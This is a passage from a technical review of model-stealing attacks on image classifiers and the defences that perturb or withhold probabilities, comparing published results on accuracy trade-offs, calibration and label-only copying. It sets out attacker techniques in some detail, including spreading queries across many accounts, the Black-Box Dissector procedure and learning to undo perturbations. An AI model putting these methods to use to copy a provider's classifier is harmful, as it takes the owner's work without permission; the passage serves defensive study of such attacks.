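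This worked far better than the confidence threshold. When 95% of honest queries passed, only 0.03% of the attacker's queries passed on CIFAR-10, and 5.7% passed when the honest images came from STL-10. Copies made with Knockoff Nets and two data-free attacks did little better than guessing on all five datasets, and the target lost less than half a point of accuracy. The paper's figures for adaptive misinformation and the diverse ensemble match the 2021 results to the decimal, so they probably come from there rather than from new tests on the paper's own targets.

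An attacker could try to hide strange images among genuine ones. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker mixed 5,000 genuine images evenly into a larger set of CIFAR-100 images. The copy's accuracy was 89.4% without the defence and 27.5% with it. A copy trained on the 5,000 genuine images alone reached 70.5%, so mixing in the other images lowered the copy's accuracy when the defence was used.

The defence cannot stop an attacker who has 5,000 genuine images and sends only those, because the same test would give the service little reason to flag them. The paper replies that someone with enough suitable data could train a classifier without stealing one. But that person would also need labels, which the service sells and which are often much harder to collect than images.

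Judging queries by account also gives attackers a reason to open more accounts. The service fills each new window with features from its own training data so that new customers aren't flagged at once. An attacker's first few queries may therefore get true answers. If each account yielded 16 true answers, collecting 50,000 would take about 3,100 accounts. The paper describes thousands of accounts as a serious expense, but the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000.

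### Detectors after 2025

*FlowGuard* (2026) argues that earlier detectors need many queries from one identity before they can raise an alarm, and proposes a detector that ignores who sent each query. It is designed for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks.

*DiMEx* (2026) presents a new data-free attack and a defence against it. In the defence, the service trains several small models on different parts of its data and checks how many agree with the main model's top label. Generated queries tend to exploit quirks of the main model, so the small models often disagree about them. The service also watches for sequences of queries that look like a search. Difficult images from honest users might cause disagreement too, so the disagreement threshold has the same problem as τ.

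*MISLEADER* (Cheng, 2025) drops the assumption that attackers send out-of-distribution inputs. The defender simulates an attacker's queries by altering its own data, and trains an ensemble to stay accurate on normal inputs while being hard to copy. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects classifiers of graph data, still assumes that attack queries are likely to be out-of-distribution and calibrates its defence on an auxiliary set of such inputs.

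## What do honest users lose, and how much protection does it buy?

Each of these defences has a setting that trades usefulness to customers for protection: β in reverse sigmoid, ε in MAD and gradient redirection, and τ in adaptive misinformation. Results at different settings are hard to compare, so researchers usually draw a trade-off curve.

### Reading a trade-off curve

To draw the curve, researchers run the defence at several settings and train a copy against each one. They plot the copy's accuracy on the horizontal axis and the target's on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the upper right, with the undefended classifier. The ideal defence would be at the same height but far to the left, where the copy's accuracy is no better than chance. On a good curve, the copy's accuracy falls a long way before the target's does.

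Orekondy and colleagues add a diagonal line where the target and the copy are equally accurate, and call the settings above it reasonable. This standard is easy to meet, since all six of their undefended targets met it too.

Ullah and Khojasteh propose a stricter test, which a defence passes only if it lowers the copy's accuracy by more than one point for each point the target loses. Otherwise, the owner might as well sell a worse classifier. On the plot, the break-even line passes through the undefended point, parallel to the diagonal. Antidistillation scores without the per-input limit fail the test, because they lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.48 points for each point the target lost on CIFAR-100, and by 0.85 on CIFAR-10.

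*Model Privacy* (2025) recommends comparing defences only when they harm honest users equally, much as statisticians compare tests at the same false-alarm rate. It measures this harm by averaging a loss function that represents the user's interests over an honest user's queries. Accuracy reflects the harm to someone who uses only the top label, and L1 distance roughly approximates the harm to someone who uses the probabilities to weigh risks.

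### Why one measure misleads

A provider can make the accuracy cost of a defence look like zero by raising the softmax temperature T, which changes each probability to

ỹₖ = yₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ yⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 nothing changes. As T grows, all the probabilities approach 1/K, but their order stays the same.

| True answer | T = 5 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) | (0.344, 0.328, 0.328) |
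| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.41, 0.32, 0.28) | (0.337, 0.333, 0.330) |

At T = 100, the target is exactly as accurate as before, but a customer can hardly tell a near-certain answer from a doubtful one. Mazeika and colleagues object to judging defences by accuracy alone for this reason. When they compare defences at a fixed loss of accuracy, they exclude any result whose average L1 distance is above 1.0, which removes every reverse sigmoid result from that part of the comparison.

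L1 distance alone doesn't show whether a perturbation flips the predicted label, which even a tiny change can do when the top two classes are nearly tied. Such near-ties are fairly common on some datasets. Ullah and Khojasteh counted the inputs whose top class was less than about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, and found 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 9.4% on Tiny-ImageNet and 13.4% on CIFAR-100. Customers who send such inputs suffer most of the accuracy loss.

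Another problem is that Mazeika and colleagues average the distance over the attacker's queries, not honest customers' queries. This makes little difference for MAD or GRAD², which alter every answer. But adaptive misinformation is supposed to change the attacker's answers a lot and leave most honest customers' answers alone, so the measure probably overstates how much honest customers lose.

### The defences under the same test

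Mazeika and colleagues tested the defences on three classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 (94.0% accuracy), CIFAR-100 (75.0%) and the bird dataset CUB200 (81.4%), against two kinds of attacker. The better-informed attacker sent ImageNet pictures from classes that overlap with the target's. The other sent unrelated pictures: CIFAR-100 images to the CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-10 images to the CIFAR-100 classifier, and Caltech256 images to the bird classifier.

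The first table gives the copy's error rate, in percent, when the defence lowers the target's accuracy by 1, 2 or 5 points. A higher error rate means better protection.

| Target and queries | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0 | 10.4 / 11.9 / 16.3 | 12.6 / 16.4 / 22.6 | 16.4 / 21.5 / 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2 | 12.7 / 14.3 / 21.7 | 15.1 / 18.0 / 25.9 | 17.5 / 20.5 / 22.4 |
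| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5 | 38.2 / 40.6 / 46.6 | 43.0 / 46.8 / 49.2 | 43.4 / 47.6 / 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5 | 47.6 / 51.0 / 60.2 | 52.2 / 53.6 / 58.6 | 55.2 / 59.3 / 63.7 |
| CUB200, related | 40.3 | 53.8 / 58.6 / 66.8 | 49.6 / 52.3 / 56.0 | 54.1 / 56.4 / 60.7 |
| CUB200, unrelated | 41.3 | 64.7 / 70.6 / – | 55.4 / 57.7 / 62.1 | 57.9 / 60.7 / 65.2 |

All three defences beat the break-even rule when the target loses one point of accuracy, but the protection is modest on CIFAR-10. Against the better-informed attacker, GRAD² raises the copy's error from 9.0% to 16.4%, but the copy is still 83.6% accurate. Larger accuracy losses add less and less protection. Going from a two-point to a five-point loss adds only 1.9 points to the copy's error, which is too little to justify losing three more points of the target's accuracy.

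GRAD² gives the highest error in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but it had the advantage of using a stand-in model trained on the attacker's own queries.

Adaptive misinformation does best on CUB200 with unrelated queries, where losing one point of the target's accuracy adds 23.4 points to the copy's error. This is plausible because a bird classifier should be unsure about pictures of everyday objects, which makes them easy to flag. Mazeika and colleagues excluded the missing result at five points because its L1 distance was above 1.0. They measured that distance on the attacker's queries, so a large value may only mean that the defence was altering the answers it was supposed to alter.

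They expected adaptive misinformation to do worse relative to GRAD² when the attacker has related images than when the images are unrelated. At a one-point loss, this holds on CIFAR-10 and CUB200 but not on CIFAR-100, where GRAD² leads by 5.2 points with related images and 7.6 with unrelated ones. The unrelated images there came from CIFAR-10, and *D-ADD* found that 60% of those pass a confidence threshold on a CIFAR-100 classifier, so unrelated images are not always easy to detect.

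The second table gives the copy's error at average L1 distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Target and queries | No defence | Reverse sigmoid | Adaptive misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0 | 9.0 / 9.1 / 9.3 | 9.0 / 9.6 / 12.1 | 8.7 / 8.7 / 9.5 | 9.5 / 10.1 / 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2 | 10.7 / 10.5 / 11.1 | 10.8 / 11.5 / 12.9 | 10.5 / 10.4 / 11.5 | 10.6 / 11.7 / 17.0 |
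| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5 | 36.3 / 36.8 / 38.0 | 36.4 / 37.4 / 41.8 | 35.9 / 36.9 / 42.6 | 36.5 / 37.7 / 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5 | 46.0 / 46.9 / 50.8 | 47.5 / 50.6 / 61.2 | 45.1 / 46.7 / 52.0 | 46.3 / 48.0 / 56.8 |
| CUB200, related | 40.3 | 41.2 / 42.6 / 45.9 | 42.8 / 45.6 / 53.8 | 41.7 / 42.6 / 51.7 | 41.8 / 44.6 / 55.6 |
| CUB200, unrelated | 41.3 | 42.7 / 44.2 / 49.7 | 43.3 / 45.6 / 53.4 | 43.4 / 47.6 / 57.1 | 42.5 / 46.1 / 58.3 |

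Small changes to the probabilities give almost no protection. At a distance of 0.1, no defence adds more than 3 points to the copy's error. At 0.2, the largest increase is 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points in any experiment. With related queries, copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier defended by MAD were slightly better than copies of the undefended one, although the 0.3-point difference is probably chance.

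At 0.5, the defenses give some real protection, especially GRAD², which adds between 6.5 and 17 points. For comparison, someone attacking the undefended CIFAR-100 target gains 9 points just by sending related images instead of unrelated ones.

### Why the original papers found larger effects

Much of the difference comes from the budget. Orekondy and colleagues chose L1 distances of 0.95 to 0.99 for MAD on CIFAR-10, about twice the largest distance in the second table. Lee and colleagues went further with reverse sigmoid. Multiplying their average change per class by the number of classes gives a distance of about 0.8 on the film reviews and roughly 1.5 to 2 on most of the image datasets. (Their figure for CIFAR-10, 0.48 per class, must be a misprint, because with ten classes the average cannot exceed 0.2.)

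The datasets differ too. MAD's most striking results came from MNIST, which Mazeika and colleagues did not test. Both papers used CUB200, where a two-point loss in the defended model's accuracy lowered the copy's accuracy by 23 points in the original test and by 12 or 16 in the later one. Both drops are substantial, and different networks and query sets may explain the gap between them.

For adaptive misinformation, the attacker's knowledge matters more. Kariyappa and Qureshi reported reductions of up to 40% in the stolen model's accuracy, but they tested attackers who lacked suitable data. An attacker with related CIFAR-10 images loses only 1.4 points of accuracy when the target model loses a full point.

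Tang and colleagues tested a larger budget, with a maximum L1 distance of about 1.0, and required the top label to stay the same. To train the copies below, attackers sent unrelated natural images and used the returned probabilities unchanged.

| Target | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Reverse sigmoid | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 84.9% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
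| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 76.9% | 66.2% |
| CUB200 | 71.3% | 57.7% | 49.9% |

Even with this budget, MAD lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy by less than 4 points, compared with 21 for the bird copy. Results on one dataset therefore don't reliably predict results on another. An attacker who suspects a defence can also train the copy differently, which weakens many of these results.

### Customers who rely on the confidence

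Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to sort scans and sends any scan with a top probability below 0.95 to a doctor. The provider then adds MAD with a budget of 0.2. MAD moves at least 0.1 of the probability away from the top class, so even a top probability of 1 comes back as 0.90. Every scan now goes to a doctor, even though the classifier's measured accuracy might not have changed.

The clinic could lower its threshold if it had enough labelled scans to see how the confidence scores had changed. A larger budget makes this harder, because doubtful answers can end up with higher confidence than certain ones. At a budget of 0.99, MAD cuts the confidence of a completely certain answer from 1 to 0.505. It changes a doubtful answer of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.315, 0.09, 0.595) if it picks class 3, so the doubtful answer now has the wrong label and higher confidence than the certain one.

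Lee and colleagues argue that large changes to confident answers are unlikely to affect the decision in many applications. That is reasonable if the decision depends only on the label, but not for the clinic, which uses high confidence to decide which scans can skip a doctor.

Probabilities are calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error. It sorts n answers into bins by top probability and computes

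ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average top probability. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

Papers on related privacy defences do report calibration error. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020), on attacks that reconstruct training data, uses it because returning only the label keeps accuracy high but omits useful confidence information. *Diffence* (2023) uses it to evaluate a defence that hides whether a particular record was in the training data. Direct measurements seem to be missing for defences against model stealing. The papers that introduced reverse sigmoid, MAD, adaptive misinformation and GRAD² measure accuracy and various distances between the true and altered answers, but not calibration.

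Published figures can give a rough idea of the calibration error, which is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average top probability. In Lee and colleagues' MNIST test, the target model was 99% accurate but returned a top probability of around 0.15, so its calibration error was at least about 0.84.

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) shows that this kind of damage can be hard to notice. It studies attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its labels, and finds that they cause severe miscalibration with no loss of accuracy. One of the four attacks makes the classifier underconfident, and reverse sigmoid has the same effect on confident answers.

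A small perturbation may do less harm than these examples suggest, because many classifiers are already overconfident. If a classifier is right 94% of the time but always reports nearly 100% confidence, lowering every reported confidence to 95% reduces its calibration error. But this does not help a customer find the 6% of answers that are wrong.

### Strange inputs and slow answers

Some customers treat low confidence as a warning that an input is unlike the data the classifier was built for. Tang and colleagues measured how well this works on outputs changed by their defence, ModelGuard-S, which replaces each probability vector with a stored one that has the same top label and lies within the L1 budget. They mixed each target classifier's normal images with pictures of textures or traffic signs and used the top probability to tell them apart.

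They measured AUROC, the chance that a random normal image gets a higher score than a random strange one. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does returning only the label, since every answer then looks equally certain. AUROC stayed at 0.8 or above for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or above for budgets up to 1.5.

So customers can keep a useful warning signal under a fairly large perturbation, at least with ModelGuard-S. Tang and colleagues did not run this test on the other defences. Adaptive misinformation would probably do worse, because it may give its replacement answers high confidence scores.

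Customers may also have to wait longer. Tang and colleagues compared the response times of seven defences and found a significant delay with only two, MAD and ModelGuard-W. ModelGuard-W is a version of their own method that solves an optimization problem for every query.

The provider's computing bill may matter more to it than the delay. At the speeds Mazeika and colleagues measured on CUB200, a million queries take about 740 hours of processor time with MAD and 117 with GRAD². At $0.50 per thousand queries, customers would pay $500 for the million, which with MAD is 68 cents per hour of processing, before any other costs.

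### Charging only the suspects

Wang and colleagues propose perturbing answers only for accounts that a detector has flagged. The provider decides how accurate those answers should be, and their method, Caliber, calculates how much random noise to add to the scores before softmax. All other accounts get the true scores.

Noise that barely affects one model can ruin another, so Wang and colleagues scale it by the median gap between each model's two highest scores. They tested more than thirty combinations of model and dataset. When they fitted the noise to each model separately, the accuracy missed the chosen level by 0.6% to 1.4% on average.

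Copies generally lost about as much accuracy as the provider had chosen to take away. Only flagged accounts get the worse classifier; if every customer did, this would be a poor result under the break-even rule. Honest customers lose accuracy only when the detector flags them by mistake, but their loss can be much larger than the one to five points in the first table. In tests on language models, the provider set flagged accounts to between 60% and 90% of normal accuracy.

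Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag accounts more freely if it adds noise to their outputs instead of banning them. But this also means flagging more honest customers, who may be worse off than if the provider had banned them, because they may keep using plausible wrong answers without knowing to complain or go elsewhere.

### Whether any company does this

There is evidence that companies have withheld probabilities, but not that they have altered them. In 2022, Mazeika and colleagues reported that two commercial language model services truncated their lists of probabilities, with OpenAI's API returning the top 2% of values and AI21 Studio the top 0.03%. Truncation gives customers less information but does not alter the remaining probabilities.

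IBM's 2017 patent application shows that at least one large company considered altering probabilities, but it is not evidence that IBM ever did so for paying customers. The papers that introduced the main defences report tests on the researchers' own classifiers and do not name any service that uses the defences.

Companies may use this defense commercially without disclosing it, since they would have good reason to keep quiet about altering their answers. A customer who sees only the altered probabilities would find it hard to tell that they had been changed.

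## What does an attacker lose by using only the top label?

An attacker who suspects that a service alters its probabilities can ignore them and train the copy on the top labels alone. This label-only attack requires no knowledge of the defence and no extra queries, because the attacker can get the top label from each stored answer. It also limits how much any defence that preserves accuracy can achieve.

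### A ceiling on protection

If a defence never changes the top label, an attacker who keeps only the labels has the same training set as a customer of a service that returns nothing else. Let A_prob be the accuracy of a copy trained on the true probabilities, A_label the accuracy of one trained on labels, and A_alt the accuracy of one trained on the altered probabilities. The attacker can train copies both ways from the same answers and keep the better one, which has accuracy

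max(A_alt, A_label) ≥ A_label.

However the defence changes the other probabilities, this attacker loses at most A_prob − A_label. A provider could get the same protection by returning only labels. An accuracy-preserving defence can improve on that only by giving honest customers some usable confidence information.

The ceiling applies to MAD-argmax, to ModelGuard-S (Tang and colleagues), and to reverse sigmoid at settings that leave every top label unchanged. Lee and colleagues accepted this ceiling when they designed reverse sigmoid.

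### Measuring the gap

With 19,200 queries to the CIFAR-10 target, Lee and colleagues' copy reached 82% agreement with the target when there was no defence, 40% under reverse sigmoid, and 78% when it was trained on labels alone. Switching to labels recovered 38 of the 42 points lost to the defence. With true probabilities, the attacker needed only 4,800 queries to reach 78%, a quarter of the number needed with labels. At $0.50 per thousand queries, using labels raises the attacker's cost from $2.40 to $9.60.

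Their abstract gives a much larger factor, up to 64, which comes from MNIST. There the copy reached 97% agreement when trained on probabilities for 300 images, and 96% when trained on labels for 19,200. The agreement levels differ, so the factor of 64 is only approximate. It may also exaggerate the difference, because agreement rises slowly near its maximum and a copy trained on labels might have reached 95% with far fewer images.

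Orekondy and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 queries, a copy trained on labels was only 0.2 points less accurate than one trained on probabilities. Other studies found much larger gaps on the same dataset. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and every paper that compared labels with probabilities got better copies from probabilities. The table combines some of the results from that review with the two above.

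| Images sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier | Queries | Measure | From probabilities | From labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images like the training data | 19,200 | agreement | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | accuracy | 78.7% | 78.5% | 0.2 |
| Unrelated, 100,000 images | 100,000 | accuracy | 88.2% | 53.6% | 34.6 |
| Unrelated, chosen by active learning | 10,000 | agreement | 77.3% | 64.2% | 13.1 |
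| Unrelated, improved by model inversion | 10,000 | agreement | 77.8% | 75.4% | 2.4 |
| Computer-generated, first attack | 8 million | accuracy | 91.2% | 84.5% | 6.7 |
| Computer-generated, second attack | 20 million | accuracy | 91.3% | 78.7% | 12.6 |

The gap of 34.6 points comes from *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. All these targets have ten classes, so the size of the gap must depend heavily on the choice of images and how the attacker trains the copy. Orekondy and colleagues' copy also had less accuracy to lose, since it reached only 78.7% even with the full probabilities.

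### Why more classes widen the gap

A label amounts to a vector with all its probability on the top class, so its L1 distance from the target's true output is 2(1 − yₜ), where yₜ is the target's probability for that class. If the target is 99% sure, the distance is 0.02 and the attacker loses almost nothing. When there are many classes, the target often spreads its probability widely on an unfamiliar picture, and the label then leaves out most of the output.

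*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) gives an example from a classifier of 200 bird species. For one ImageNet picture, the classifier's two highest probabilities were 0.136 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.117 for the common yellowthroat. The top label gives the hummingbird a probability of 1 and every other species 0, which is an L1 distance of 1.73 from the classifier's full output. The probabilities for the two species depended on different parts of the picture, so a copy trained on the label learns nothing from the part that resembled a yellowthroat.

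The attacker also gets fewer labels per class when there are many classes. If 50,000 queries fell evenly across the classes, a ten-class target would supply 5,000 labels per class and the bird classifier only 250. With probability vectors, every query would give the attacker information about all 200 species.

Orekondy and colleagues measured their largest loss, 23.4 points, on CUB200. If that holds at the full 50,000 queries, the copy's accuracy falls from 65.1% to about 42%. MAD had about the same effect on a copy trained on its altered probabilities, but lowered the target's accuracy by two points. On this dataset, withholding the probabilities may protect as well as MAD without making any labels wrong, but customers lose all the confidence information.

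### Why more queries narrow it

An attacker can make up for missing probabilities with more queries, because the labels of many similar images show where a decision boundary runs. In the active-learning attack from the table, labels gave 64.2% agreement after 10,000 queries and 78.4% after 30,000. Probability vectors gave 77.3% after 10,000, so labels took about three times as many queries to reach similar agreement, close to Lee and colleagues' factor of four.

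A copy trained only on top labels learns the target's decisions sooner than its confidence. Lee and colleagues found that even after 19,200 queries, such a copy's probabilities were noticeably further from the target's than those of a copy trained on probabilities. They suggest this could hinder an attacker who wants to use the copy to craft images that fool the target.

### What labels do to each defence

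Orekondy and colleagues found that copies trained only on top labels recovered up to the full accuracy they reach without a defence, when tested against reverse sigmoid and MAD-argmax. Kariyappa and Qureshi also found that reverse sigmoid was only marginally better than no defence once the attacker used labels.

Plain MAD kept its 9-point reduction on CIFAR-10 because it changes some of the labels. If it mixes in a class that had almost no probability, the top label changes when

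yₜ < ε / (2 − ε).

This affects only answers with a top probability below one third at a budget of 0.5, but every answer below about 0.90 at a budget of 0.95. Since classifiers tend to be less sure about unrelated images, the attacker probably gets more of the wrong labels than honest customers do.

Mazeika and colleagues tested GRAD² on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against attackers who sent unrelated images and trained copies on only the top labels. Under a weak defence, these copies made more errors than copies trained on the altered probabilities. The label-trained copies did comparatively better as the defence grew more aggressive, but in most settings the attacker still got a better copy by using the probabilities.

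Studies disagree about whether an attacker loses anything by using only the top label against MAD. Orekondy and colleagues found labels to be the attacker's best choice. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that when the attacker used Knockoff Nets, labels produced worse copies than the returned probabilities, both against MAD and against their own defense, adaptive misinformation. With JBDA, labels sometimes worked better, depending on how much accuracy the defender gave up.

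The budget's size might explain part of this. In the three-class example used for MAD, the classifier's true output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the top label changes at a budget of 0.675. The angles below measure how far each kind of output turns the copy's training step away from the true gradient.

| Budget | Returned vector | Training on the vector | Training on its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.51, 0.14, 0.35) | 43° | 9° |
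| 0.7 | (0.43, 0.12, 0.45) | 72° | 129° |

At the smaller budget, keeping only the top label removes nearly all of the perturbation. At the larger one, the label is wrong and pushes training in the wrong direction, while the full probability vector still gives the true class a probability of 0.43. Kariyappa and Qureshi increased MAD's budget until the target's accuracy reached zero, at which point labels should be useless. This doesn't explain everything, since the two studies also used different networks and training settings, and neither tested this explanation.

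### An attack built for labels

Most of these label-only attackers trained their copies in the usual way and simply left out the probabilities. *Black-Box Dissector* describes an attack that tries to recover what the label hides. It repeats three steps:

1. Query the target, then train the copy on the returned labels.
2. Use the copy to estimate which part of each picture led to its label. Cover a rectangle there with random pixels and send some of the covered pictures to the target. A new label may reveal a runner-up class. An unchanged label suggests that the copy was relying on the wrong part of the picture, and training on both versions helps correct this.
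3. Take further pictures, cover random parts of each one several times, and average the copy's own predictions. Train on these averages as well as on the target's labels.

The third step needs no queries and reduces overfitting, in which a copy memorizes its training labels but does worse on new images. Copies trained on labels for unrelated pictures are prone to overfitting.

With 30,000 queries, including those for covered pictures, the attack raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.4% with ordinary label training to 80.5%. On the bird dataset, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 36.3%, or to 44.4% when the attacker also selected the pictures more carefully. The target model for birds scored 77.1%, so returning only labels still offered considerable protection there.

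Wang and colleagues then tested the attack against two accuracy-trading defences on CIFAR-10. All the attackers used only labels.

| | No defence | Adaptive misinformation, τ = 0.7 | Adaptive misinformation, τ = 0.9 | MAD, ε = 0.5 | MAD, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 91.6% | 89.1% | 85.1% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| Copy, Knockoff Nets | 74.4% | 73.6% | 55.0% | 71.8% | 58.0% |
| Copy, Black-Box Dissector | 80.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
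| Copy, without the third step | 79.0% | 73.6% | 61.8% | 78.9% | 76.5% |

Both defences, at their strongest settings, lowered the copy's accuracy far more than the target's when the attacker used Knockoff Nets. But when the attacker used Black-Box Dissector, the target lost more accuracy than the copy: 6.4 points against 6.1 with adaptive misinformation at τ = 0.9, and 2.1 against 1.2 with MAD at ε = 0.8.

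Much of this effect comes from the averaged predictions, especially against adaptive misinformation. They probably help because they dilute the wrong labels. Simpler measures against overfitting may help too. In the undefended test, doubling the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the full attack's accuracy from 80.5% to 81.7%.

### Better images and a better start

Oliynyk and colleagues studied label-only attackers with fewer disadvantages. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers in 180 configurations each, and many of the copies started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one copy on 45,000 of the target's own training images, labeled by the target. It reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with the target's 93.6%.

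An attacker rarely has the original images, but related ones also worked well. Against the same target, a smaller copy reached 89.4% when trained on images of the same ten classes from another dataset, and 77.1% when trained on images a diffusion model generated from text descriptions.

They also tested two defences that changed about 1% of the labels, one by perturbing the input images and the other the output. In most cases, the copy lost no more than one point. They conclude that no current proactive defence (one that tries to prevent theft rather than detect or prove it) can protect image classifiers from label-only attacks.

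That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The experiments used only CIFAR-10, where an attacker often loses little by using only labels, and did not include MAD, GRAD² or adaptive misinformation. The 1% limit also ruled out stronger changes. Oliynyk and colleagues chose it because wrong labels directly harm honest customers.

### Returning some wrong labels

To get past the ceiling, a defender has to change some labels. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposes doing this near the decision boundary, because many attacks concentrate their queries there. The defender defines a zone around the boundary and randomizes the answers inside it. The method uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an answer can reveal.

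Changing labels near the boundary reduces accuracy relatively little because many of them are already wrong. Suppose 10% of honest queries to a two-class service fall in the zone near the boundary, the classifier is right on 70% of them, and the service flips a quarter of the labels there. Accuracy inside the zone falls from 70% to 60%, which lowers overall accuracy by one point and affects only customers with difficult inputs.

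An attacker can reduce the effect of random flips by sending more queries. If nine similar images lie on the same side of the boundary and each label has an independent 25% chance of flipping, the majority label is wrong only about 5% of the time. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that services with defences based on differential privacy and monitoring remained vulnerable to an attack that needed no prior knowledge of the model's parameters.

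Ordinary training can also average out mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues' 96.7% copy, trained on the target's labels, reproduced 98.4% of the target's correct predictions on test images but only 21.1% of its errors. Those errors were natural, and deliberate ones might be harder to average out. Still, a small number of scattered wrong labels may harm the customers who receive them more than the attacker.

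Wrong labels are a much better defense when nearly all of them go to the attacker, as with the random labels that D-ADD returns to suspicious accounts. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested D-ADD against DFMS, an attack that generates its own images and uses only labels. The copy's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.7% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, while the target's accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points.

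This is a clear exception to Oliynyk and colleagues' conclusion. But the attackers in their experiments sent images of the same kinds of things the target was built to recognize, and D-ADD would probably flag such images less often.

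## Can an attacker recover the true probabilities?

An attacker who trains a copy only on labels avoids the perturbation but loses the other information in the probabilities. A recovery attack tries to keep that information by estimating the true probability vectors from the altered ones and training the copy on the estimates. If the estimates are good, the defence no longer protects the model but still makes its outputs less useful to honest customers.

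### Averaging repeated answers

Recovery is easiest against a defence that adds fresh random noise to each answer. If the noise has a mean of zero, averaging m answers to the same image divides the noise's typical size by √m, so averaging 100 answers reduces it to a tenth. But repeated queries add to the attacker's bill. At $0.50 per thousand queries, sending 50,000 images 100 times each costs $2,500, compared with $25 for sending each image once.

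The noise may have a nonzero mean, for instance because the service has to remove negative probabilities. The average of repeated responses then converges to a vector that differs from the true one. Tang and colleagues therefore treat a noisy defence as equivalent to a deterministic one that always returns this average, provided the attacker can send unlimited queries.

An attacker gains nothing by repeating a query against a deterministic defence such as MAD. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) likewise argues that, in attacks that search for images that fool a classifier, averaging reduces variance but does not remove a deterministic bias.

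The defence also has to keep giving the same answer to the same image over time. Tang and colleagues tried a preliminary version of their defence whose answers could change as it handled more queries. When they sent the same 50,000 images twice, fewer than 5% of the answers changed, but averaging the two versions of those answers brought them 31% to 46% closer to the true probabilities. GRAD² might have the same weakness if a live service kept retraining its stand-in.

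In *ADAGE*, Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026) tested how much an attacker gains by repeating queries and averaging the answers. Their defence protects graph networks, which classify items by their links to other items, and it adds more noise as a customer's queries cover more of the graph. On a network of research papers, fewer than 200 repeats per query barely helped the attacker. When the service returned feature vectors, even 2,000 repeats left the copy's accuracy about 14% below that of a copy made without the defence. Repeating each of the attacker's 226 different queries 2,000 times would take about 450,000 queries. Xu and colleagues add that the defender could make averaging useless by using the same noise whenever a query is repeated.

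### Averaging over altered images

Orekondy and colleagues found that sending cropped or mirrored versions of each image did not defeat MAD. Tang and colleagues tested a similar smoothing attack on more defences, averaging the answers to three altered versions of each image. This attack needs three times as many queries, and it did little to undo the perturbations. Under MAD, smoothing raised the copy's accuracy by 2.2 points on Caltech256 and lowered it by 1.1 on CUB200. Under reverse sigmoid, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on Caltech256 and 4.5 on CUB200. Smoothing also lowered the accuracy of the undefended CUB200 copy from 71.3% to 66.1%, possibly because cropping removes details that distinguish one bird from another.

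Smoothing worked better when the service returned only labels. If two versions of a picture are labelled a hummingbird and one a yellowthroat, averaging gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which restores some of the information missing from a single label. Smoothing raised the copy's accuracy by 2.7 to 5.7 points on the four datasets. An attacker can do the same with the labels from any accuracy-preserving defence, so these defences can protect less than the results of ordinary label-only training suggest.

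### Learning to undo the change

An attacker could also learn the inverse of the perturbation from examples. Lee and colleagues tried this against reverse sigmoid in 2018. They fitted a linear regression and a small neural network to 16,670 pairs of true and altered probability vectors from the CIFAR-10 target. A real attacker would not have these pairs. Both models recovered some of the lost information. The network recovered more than the regression, but it worked less well where the perturbation was large.

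Yet the copy trained on the network's estimates, which reached 22% agreement, did worse than one trained directly on the altered answers. So estimates that are closer to the true probabilities on average can still be worse for training, perhaps because they more often rank the wrong class first.

*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no true vectors from the target. The attacker trains several small classifiers on public data and applies known defences to their outputs, producing as many pairs of true and altered vectors as needed. The attacker then uses these examples to train one model to identify which defence a service is using and another to estimate the true vectors from the altered ones. The method relies on a defence changing the outputs of different classifiers in similar ways.

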